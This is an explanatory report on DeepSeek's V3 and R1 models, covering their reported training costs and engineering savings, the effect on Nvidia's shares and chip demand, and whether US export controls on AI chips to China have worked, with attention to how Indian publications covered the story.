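# DeepSeek, chip controls and compute: the questions in Anil Sasi's reporting

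## Anil Sasi's reporting and the release of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the time on tests of mathematics and programming, and let anyone download and run it. The company had trained its models on a reduced version of Nvidia's leading chip because US export controls kept the full version out of China. It reported a training cost far below those of its American rivals. Within a week technology shares had fallen sharply, and people in India and elsewhere were arguing about how much computing power is needed to build advanced AI.

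The journalist Anil Sasi writes for The Indian Express, an Indian daily. Oak (2026), in a commentary for a defence research institute in New Delhi, cites a January 2026 article by Sasi in that newspaper about the Indian Department of Atomic Energy's plans for light-water reactors. No article by Sasi on DeepSeek, Nvidia or AI chips was available to read, so the views below are those of the people and publications named with them.

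### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and is its controlling shareholder. Liang also heads High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the output of mathematical models. An unsigned explainer in The Indian Express of 29 January 2025 traces Liang's AI work to 2019 and a High-Flyer company dedicated to AI research. The explainer also mentions a Reuters report that High-Flyer owns patents on the clusters of chips that train AI models. India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) reprinted the explainer in its *Newspaper Clippings* (2025).

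High-Flyer collected chips well before it had a chatbot to sell. DeepSeek has said it has access to 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to Fortune (2025). Liang later told an interviewer that the stockpile came from curiosity, with no business plan, according to the trade magazine Electronics For You. In 2023 the fund announced an independent research group, which became DeepSeek, to work on artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that could do most intellectual tasks people can. Liang said the fund's difficulty was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

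DeepSeek was a new company, but it had a wealthy parent, a stock of chips and staff with years of practice in getting more out of them, which should make its later results less surprising. Gregory Allen testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that some of DeepSeek's methods reflected High-Flyer's background in machine learning and intensive optimisation. Several newspapers in January 2025 presented DeepSeek as a small start-up that had come from nowhere.

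### What a GPU does, and what the H800 lacks

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them. Training sets the weights. The model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program measures how wrong the prediction was, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps across the whole body of text, which for DeepSeek's V3 model was 14.8 trillion tokens.

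Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is called a FLOP, and the number of FLOPs in a training run is its training compute. People in the field also use "compute" to mean the chips that do the work.

Most of those chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first designed them to draw the images in video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and they turned out to suit the mathematics of neural networks as well. The best cost about $40,000 each, according to the Oman Observer's *A peep into DeepSeek*. A large model needs far more than one GPU, so engineers divide the model and the text among thousands of them, and the chips have to exchange partial results throughout the run. Moving data between chips can take more electricity than running the chips themselves, and GPUs sit idle while they wait for data.

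The H800 differs from the H100 in the speed of its links to other chips. The US rules of October 2022 restricted the sale to China of chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links, which ruled out the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then made versions with the same calculating speed but slower links. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes of data a second with other chips in the same server, while an H800 can exchange up to 400. The two are equally fast at the arithmetic that AI training mostly relies on. A year after the original rules, the US government extended the ban to the H800.

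The explainer in The Indian Express correctly noted the H800's lower bandwidth between chips but wrongly described it as an older generation of GPU. Other Indian coverage spoke of old American chips. The H800 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and reached the market after it. Apart from the lower bandwidth, DeepSeek had close to the best hardware of the day, but a reader who trusted this coverage would have thought it had managed with obsolete chips. DeepSeek's engineers reportedly worked around the bandwidth limit with low-level code that made better use of each chip's memory.

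Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* cites DeepSeek's own technical report, which lists a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips and a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so if all the chips ran without a break, the work took about 1,360 hours, or a little under two months.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3 and its technical report in December 2024. V3 is a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks by its makers or others. It uses a design called a "mixture of experts". In an ordinary model, every token passes through the entire network. In V3, a small routing component sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can be very large while each token needs relatively little calculation. The Indian Express helpfully compared this to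 a team of specialist models answering a question together, although the experts are parts of a single model, train together, and seldom specialise in a human subject such as poetry or law. The design also reduces traffic between chips, where the H800 is weak.

V3 outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many benchmarks. Those were then among the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Specialists noticed before the general press, which mostly paid no attention until the following month. Some of the press then got the order of events wrong. For example, the business daily Mint dated V3 to 10 January 2025, about two weeks after its actual release.

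R1 was the model that attracted wide attention. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further, largely on problems with checkable solutions, and strengthening whatever had led to correct answers. The result was a reasoning model, which Matt Sheehan described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) as one that works through an extended chain of logic before it gives an answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, often a great many, and draws on them in its final answer. This extra text takes extra compute each time someone asks a question, so a reasoning model shifts part of the computing from training to use.

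OpenAI had pioneered the approach in 2024 with its o1 model. Users could not see o1's full chain of reasoning, while R1 displayed its own. R1 was also reportedly 90 to 95 per cent cheaper to use than o1.

DeepSeek released both models with open weights, so anyone could download them, run them on their own machines and build on them. Newspapers generally called the models "open source", though strictly that term implies that outsiders have what they need to rebuild a model from scratch. DeepSeek described its methods in papers but did not release its training data.

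Governments could use DeepSeek's model through the company's app or run a downloaded copy. The app sends what users type to servers in China, as the company's privacy policy states, but a downloaded copy need not send data anywhere. Indian officials drew this distinction when they spoke to The Economic Times, whose report appears in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* of 30 January 2025. They said they were watching the app and would act if a problem with data transfers arose, as India had done in 2020 when it banned TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese apps. Within a day or so, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers.

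By 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value the same day.

### How Indian publications took the news

Much of the early Indian coverage treated DeepSeek as good news for countries without much compute. In *DeepSeek May Boost Race for India AI Model*, published in Mint on 29 January, D'Monte and Das (2025) took the release to suggest that models in countries like India could be effective without exorbitantly priced GPUs or gigantic data centres. Their evidence was V3's use of H800s and its reported cost of under $6 million, which they compared with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent in a year on training and operating ChatGPT. The comparison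 is weak because DeepSeek's figure covers training one model, while OpenAI's covers a year of training plus serving a very large number of users.

The day before, Mint (2025) had printed a warning from Jibu Elias, who led work on responsible computing in India for the Mozilla Foundation, that no third party had yet verified DeepSeek's achievements. Elias also thought researchers needn't worry about data going to China, since they could run the model locally. Elias concluded from the episode that India's top institutions needed much more research money to produce frugal inventions of their own.

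Gautam Shroff, a professor at IIIT-Delhi and a former head of research at Tata Consultancy Services, told The Indian Express that after R1 "India could do a Mangalyaan in AI", referring to the Indian spacecraft that reached Mars for a fraction of what other countries had spent. Mayank Vatsa of IIT-Jodhpur also cited the space agency as an example. Shroff explained DeepSeek's success by saying that a country denied a technology will find a cleverer way round. But Shroff also said that although R1 had beaten the benchmark tests, it remained to be seen how DeepSeek would serve half a billion people a day. Shroff thought Indian companies had neither the capacity nor even the desire to build foundation models.

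The same article attributed a cost of about $6 million and a cluster of around 2,000 GPUs to R1. Both figures come from the technical report on V3, published weeks before R1's public release, so they exclude the further training that turned V3 into R1.

National pride contributed a good deal to the reaction. The Hindi daily NavBharat Times, in an article that DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* of 31 January reprinted, presented a planned Indian language model as revenge for an insult by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said on a visit to India that a country like India would struggle to build something like ChatGPT. The newspaper reported that the government expected to have its own model within ten months, and that the head of DRDO had concluded from DeepSeek that making an AI model doesn't require billions of dollars. In support, it compared $5 million for DeepSeek with $13 billion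 of Microsoft funding for OpenAI. This comparison is looser than Mint's, because an investment in a company differs from the cost of a model.

An opinion article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, rejected the admiring tone. It attributed DeepSeek's rise in part to Nvidia chips that the company had obtained through gaps in the American rules, and argued that discussion should focus on the consequences of an opaque regime controlling such technology. If the article is right about the chips, DeepSeek is not much of a model for India, because its achievement would have depended partly on chips that the controls were supposed to block.

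In February, the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog (2025), set out the official view in a discussion paper. It argued that DeepSeek had shown developers could build high-performing models with far fewer resources than people had thought, and that this threatened the advantage large technology companies get from their wealth. NITI Aayog also expected freely available models to push prices down across the industry, found the outcome of the American chip controls ironic, and credited research and talent with overcoming even a shortage of capital. The last point fits poorly with DeepSeek's own history, since Liang had said the fund was never short of money.

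In these first weeks, neither the enthusiasts nor the sceptics had the evidence to settle three questions. How much did it really cost DeepSeek to train its models, and would cheaper training reduce or increase demand for Nvidia's chips? Did a strong model trained on H800s show that export controls fail, and that compute-based governance (the attempt to steer AI development by controlling, counting or monitoring compute) fails in general? And could India build its own foundation models, when its companies had so far preferred to use other people's?

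## How cheaply DeepSeek trained its models, and what that meant for Nvidia

In January 2025, many investors and commentators concluded that DeepSeek had shown that capable AI models no longer required huge spending. American companies were spending billions of dollars on chips, and a small Chinese company had apparently matched their models for a few million. Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* recounts how quickly that story spread once share prices fell. Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of training a model of any given ability had been falling for years, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was about as cheap as the trend predicted. In his account, what was new was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected drop in cost.

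### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous $5.576 million figure for the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's engineers needed about 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of text, or 3.7 days on their 2,048 H800 chips. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. The engineers calculated the cost by multiplying the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

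So the figure is a calculation, not a sum that DeepSeek paid. At $3 an hour, the same work would have come to $8.4 million. A rental price includes a share of the chip's purchase price and its electricity, but only for the hours of the final run. The engineers stated that they had left out their earlier research and their trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. It leaves out the training of an R1-type model whose outputs they used to tune V3, since 5,000 hours could hardly have been enough to train that model too.

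In *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that quoting the headline figure was like quoting one part of a product's bill of materials as its entire cost. They wrote that one of V3's main inventions had taken a whole team several months. They also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, which would mean that OpenAI had in effect paid for part of the work.

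DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, when the journal Nature printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The additional training cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the computing time behind that figure. DeepSeek ran the 512 chips for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero, a trial version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to make R1 itself. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

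| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: example answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

In January Patel and colleagues had suspected DeepSeek of hiding R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more chips than it had publicly implied. The published figure of $294,000 is small and fits Amodei's guess at the time that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. But like the V3 figure, it leaves out some costs, including DeepSeek's earlier tests of its methods on a smaller model using A100 chips.

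The cost of the whole company is much harder to establish. Patel and colleagues, writing for an outside firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: about 10,000 each of the H800 and H100, and a large number of H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia made for China. They put the cost of the servers at around $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Amodei used the same total of 50,000 chips and warned that no one could be certain of it.

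If the estimate is roughly right, V3's training used about 4 per cent of the stock. 50,000 H800s could have completed the 2.788 million GPU-hours in a little over two days. DeepSeek would have had enough chips to run many failed experiments before the run it reported, and a company hoping to repeat its result for $6 million would already need to know what DeepSeek had learned from them.

### Where the savings came from

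The run itself was still cheap, and the engineers documented why. The largest saving came from the mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion weights, also called parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The router scores every expert on how well it suits the token and picks the eight with the highest scores. Those eight process the token, along with a shared part of the network that handles every token. The model then adds up their outputs, counting those of higher-scoring experts more heavily. The unused experts still take up memory.

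A well-known weakness of this design is that the router may keep choosing the same few experts, overloading the chips that hold them while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because training then has two goals. DeepSeek's program instead adjusts the experts' scores after every training step, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their answers count.

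V3 also needs less memory. To produce the next token, a language model uses data from every earlier token in the conversation. It stores two lists of numbers for each of them, called keys and values, to avoid calculating them again. In a long conversation, these lists take up much of a chip's memory. V3 uses a matrix to compress each token's data into one much shorter list, which it stores, and other matrices to recover the keys and values when it needs them. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93 per cent. This mostly makes the model cheaper to use, so it helps to explain DeepSeek's low prices more than its low training bill.

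DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, and it also saves memory. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so one unusually large number in a batch can cause the small ones to be rounded to zero. The engineers therefore divided the numbers into small groups, some with as few as 128 numbers, and gave each group its own scale. They also found that the H800 kept too few digits when it added up many 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. Their code moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts of the model stayed at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of a 16-bit run.

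DeepSeek's engineers said they were the first to demonstrate 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues replied that leading American laboratories had been doing it for some time. Both may be right, since the American companies publish little about their methods.

The last group of savings dealt with the slow links between H800 chips. V3's experts are spread across many chips, which constantly have to send tokens to one another. Without DeepSeek's scheduling program, DualPipe, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DualPipe splits the work into small pieces and pairs them, so that a chip sends or receives data for one piece while it calculates another. It also feeds text into the chain of chips from both ends at once, which shortens the idle periods at the start and finish.

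The engineers then cut the traffic itself by letting each token visit at most four servers. Each server held eight chips, and the links inside it were about 3.2 times as fast as the network between servers. A token crossed the slower network once to reach each server, and the internal links carried it to the right experts. With these measures, almost all the communication took place during calculation and added almost nothing to the training time.

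### How much computing V3 took

A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active weight to make its prediction, which is two FLOPs. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much again, so the total is six. For V3:

6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Had every token passed through all 671 billion weights, the total would have been 18 times as large.

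The main run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million chip-hours, or roughly 340 trillion FLOP a second per chip. The H800 is rated at about 990 trillion a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak and a sixth of their 8-bit peak. A third of the 16-bit peak is fairly ordinary for a large training run on unrestricted chips. The scheduling and the 8-bit arithmetic seem to have brought the H800 up to normal speeds, and V3 was cheap mainly because it needed so few calculations.

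A comparison with Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, supports this. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, an essay by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated that V3 took about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and judged that it performed at least as well as Llama. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights on every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can account for nearly all of the difference in compute.

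Google had used that method for machine translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral had released Mixtral, a language model built on it, in December 2023. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concluded from this history that V3's architecture, at least, had precedents.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei's argument starts from the cost of a single American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" to train. He still considered it clearly better than V3 at practical programming. If "a few $10M's" means $30 million to $40 million, V3 cost about a fifth to a seventh as much. Newspapers had suggested a ratio of hundreds or thousands by comparing V3's $6 million with the billions a company spends in a year.

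Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware were together cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. By his dates, DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost two to three times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to a further halving of the cost. On that trend, V3 should have cost four to six times less than Sonnet, close to what DeepSeek reported.

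The result depends on the assumed trend. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, the predicted reduction is only four- to fivefold, and V3 is slightly ahead of the trend. The discount for quality was also a competitor's judgement, and Amodei was writing to defend export controls. Still, V3 is not a thousandfold improvement under any plausible assumptions. Amodei's verdict of "on-trend at best" seems a little grudging, because somebody has to make each improvement in a trend, and this time DeepSeek did. Patel and colleagues also thought falling costs were normal, but they credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach that combination of cost and ability.

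### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on Monday 27 January 2025, wiping out some $593 billion of its market value, a record for a single day. Obsolete put the total losses at nearly $1 trillion, mostly among American companies that build or supply AI infrastructure. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) linked the sell-off to R1's very low prices and the V3 cost figure, which had already been public for a month.

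Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a leading model on 2,048 reduced-capability chips, other companies would copy its methods, need fewer chips than they had planned, and cancel orders. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". When a new method doubles what AI companies get from each chip, Amodei argued, they train a better model for the same money rather than an equally good one for less. In Amodei's view, they usually raise the budget as well, because better models are worth so much more.

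Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the investors by citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Nadella expected the use of AI to grow in the same way as it became more efficient.

The paradox does not always hold. If a new method halves the number of chips needed to answer a question, and people then ask three times as many questions, demand for chips rises by half. If they ask only one and a half times as many, demand falls by a quarter. Epoch AI pointed out that in modern energy markets the extra use is usually too small to cancel the saving, and that drivers with more efficient cars mostly spend less on fuel. The effect on demand for chips depends on how readily people replace other things they buy,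 including human labour, with AI as it gets cheaper.

Epoch AI forecast that spending on compute would rise. DeepSeek's methods should also work on the largest models, which makes very large training runs more rewarding than before. Over the preceding decade, algorithms had improved rapidly while spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold. But the investors' best precedent, also in the essay, was spending on computers in the United States. It rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of the economy in 2000 as computing got cheaper, then shrank as a share even as prices kept falling. Most people who wanted a computer had one. If AI had stalled at the level of the chatbots of early 2025, something similar could have happened to Nvidia.

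### What happened to demand

Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Its revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, and the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. Anthropic, one of its customers, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

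AI got much cheaper over the same period. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These are costs of using models, while the dispute over V3 was about the cost of training one, but both bear on how many chips a given amount of AI requires.

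The forecast of weak demand was wrong. Efficiency improved at least as fast as the investors had feared, yet Nvidia's sales grew. This doesn't show that lower costs caused the growth, because models also became able to do many more kinds of work, and AI companies raised large sums to build data centres in the expectation of further progress. Nvidia's revenue also depends on its prices as well as the number of chips it sells. No one can know how many chips customers would have bought in 2026 if algorithms hadn't improved, and they might even have bought more.

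There is also some doubt about how much cheaper AI became for customers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled some 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices had roughly halved each year, a far slower fall than thirteenfold. The estimate changed considerably when Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use enough extra tokens on each task to offset the lower price per token. On that evidence, part of the growth in demand for chips came from models like R1 doing more calculation for each answer, which is not the mechanism Jevons described.

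## Whether DeepSeek showed that chip controls fail

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia sold to China legally for about a year, so the two models are weak evidence about what a strict ban would do. After R1's release, many commentators nonetheless said that the American chip controls had failed, and some said that they had backfired.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

American officials expected the October 2022 rules to push Chinese buyers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, according to CSIS. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the new limits. They didn't realise that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on A100s to slow their links, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 took only a little more engineering.

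Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it took until October 2023 to ban both chips. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, although the figure includes chips that few people use for AI.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the tighter limits. RAND put the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, but the H20's fast memory makes it good at running trained models. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of unsold stock. The administration reversed that decision in July. China's government then told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the chip, citing possible backdoors, and by August Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend production, according to *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an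 Indian policy research centre.

In January 2026 the administration opened the way to sales to China of the H200, a chip of the H100's generation that is about six times as powerful as the H20. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials now review each licence application on its merits, where they previously presumed they would refuse. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, and sellers must identify who will use the chips, including anyone who connects remotely. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. By February the government had approved a small number of chips, and it was unclear whether China would let them in.

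The latest rule concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said its rule would stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

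Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H800's is about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit equals roughly 760 H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 for V3. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

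### Whether scarcity helped DeepSeek

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls had backfired. Engineers with nearly unlimited computing power have little reason to economise, but DeepSeek's engineers couldn't keep adding more of the best chips, so they looked for more efficient ways to train. On this argument, China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods.

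The Takshashila Institution paper, which draws on another year of evidence, argues that Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with plentiful electricity, better algorithms and a large engineering workforce. The controls kept Chinese factories from making leading-edge chips, since those factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. But DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, built competitive AI anyway, so what the paper describes as "deny chips, deny AI" failed at the last step.

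DeepSeek's engineering supports some of this. The company designed its DualPipe scheduling and limited each token to four servers to cope with the H800's slow links, and a company with H100s would have needed these measures less. However, most of V3's saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which Google and Mistral had already used though neither faced an embargo. CSIS pointed out more generally that American companies also pursue efficiency, because it is profitable.

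RAND added that if a shortage of compute produced better ideas, small start-ups would be leading the field. That goes too far, because Brookings didn't need to claim that every shortage helps. DeepSeek had a rich parent company and thousands of good chips, and a moderate shortage may improve engineers' work even though a severe one would stop it.

Liang Wenfeng did not think the chip shortage was helping. He was already complaining about the embargo in July 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. CSIS cites his remark that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, and attributes the difference to the H800. The H800 alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, since DeepSeek's engineers got fairly ordinary speeds from it when training V3.

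A shortage of chips can limit a company's ability to serve users as well as to train models. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, its service suffered widespread outages and the company stopped accepting new users for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that the company lacked the chips to serve everyone.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would have become without the controls. CSIS thought China might already have been ahead without them, because its leading companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls began. Nvidia could also sell every advanced chip that its manufacturer, TSMC, could make, so a chip that didn't go to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

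The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. CSIS expected export controls to slow China at best. The Takshashila paper concedes that they may have gained the United States two or three years in leading-edge chipmaking, and that some Chinese AI companies are probably short of compute. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a delay is worth the drawbacks, including Nvidia's lost sales and a stronger Chinese effort to replace American chips.

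### Late rules, smuggling and rented chips

RAND and CSIS drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, that the government should close gaps in the controls faster. Their main example was the year-long delay in restricting the H800. RAND also pointed to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run models quickly. Reports of a coming American ban appeared in July 2024 and the ban followed in December, which gave Chinese companies five months to stockpile the memory.

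It is less clear that prompt action in 2022 would have prevented V3. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls. An A100 calculates roughly a third as fast as an H800, so V3's 2.788 million H800-hours correspond to about 9 million A100-hours. If DeepSeek had used the A100s as efficiently, all 10,000 of them could have completed the final training run in five or six weeks. A stricter rule would still have left DeepSeek with fewer chips for experiments, and its engineers might not have discovered how to train V3 with so little compute.

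Smuggling grew once the legal alternatives disappeared. Chinese companies had little reason to pay smugglers for H100s while they could legally buy H800s. Industry sources told CSIS that people were smuggling H100s on a large scale by early 2024. The Information, a technology news site, interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

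The strongest evidence of continuing leaks comes from the models themselves. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends on a starting value, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the pattern. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched for the seeds and chip layouts that would reproduce those traces in published models. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

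Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Companies need an American licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported one. Unemployment Labs estimated that each training run took about 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. The match identifies the type of chip on which a company started a model, and it is reasonable to infer that the rest of the training used the same type. The match doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

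A Chinese company could have used Blackwells abroad, and the law on this was unclear. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce global chip rules issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reported that this may have let Chinese companies obtain Blackwells through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, BIS issued guidance that such subsidiaries had needed licences all along under a 2023 requirement. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster also consider the November 2026 rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

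These findings weaken the argument that withholding chips no longer keeps a country from developing AI. The Takshashila paper's main examples were DeepSeek and Moonshot, but both companies had good Nvidia chips throughout, first H800s and then apparently Blackwells. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, better supports the argument. It says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the published weights.

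Moonshot's expectations also suggest that access to chips matters. The company usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with its next large model, and one source thought the new rule could delay the release until 2027.

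Z.AI's delay is also partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot's longer interval is still a forecast, and people close to a Chinese AI company may have reasons to emphasise the harm. But if the forecast is right, each new Moonshot model will arrive at least six months later than it otherwise would have, the kind of delay RAND and CSIS hoped for.

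### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a different objection to strict controls, which the Trump administration and Nvidia shared. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gets a huge market to itself and can spend the revenue on better chips. Chinese programmers now mostly write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips, and rewriting their programs for Huawei's chips takes time and money. The administration wanted them to keep writing for CUDA. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack".

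On this view, the United States should sell China chips a little better than Huawei's and raise the limit as Huawei improves. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that strict controls sacrifice the American chip industry to protect the companies that make AI models, and that China has enough chips, energy and talent to compete anyway.

Rhodium Group thought the policy might have worked before October 2022. Since then, Chinese companies have learned that Washington can cut them off at any time, so they have good reason to prepare. A limit that rises with Huawei's progress gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each better Huawei chip would loosen the American rules.

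Beijing can also decide how dependent its companies become on imported chips. Tang and Tran cited reports that it had approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a 70 to 30 ratio. They expected the H200 to be a stopgap while Chinese production grew. The immediate benefit to China could be large. Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

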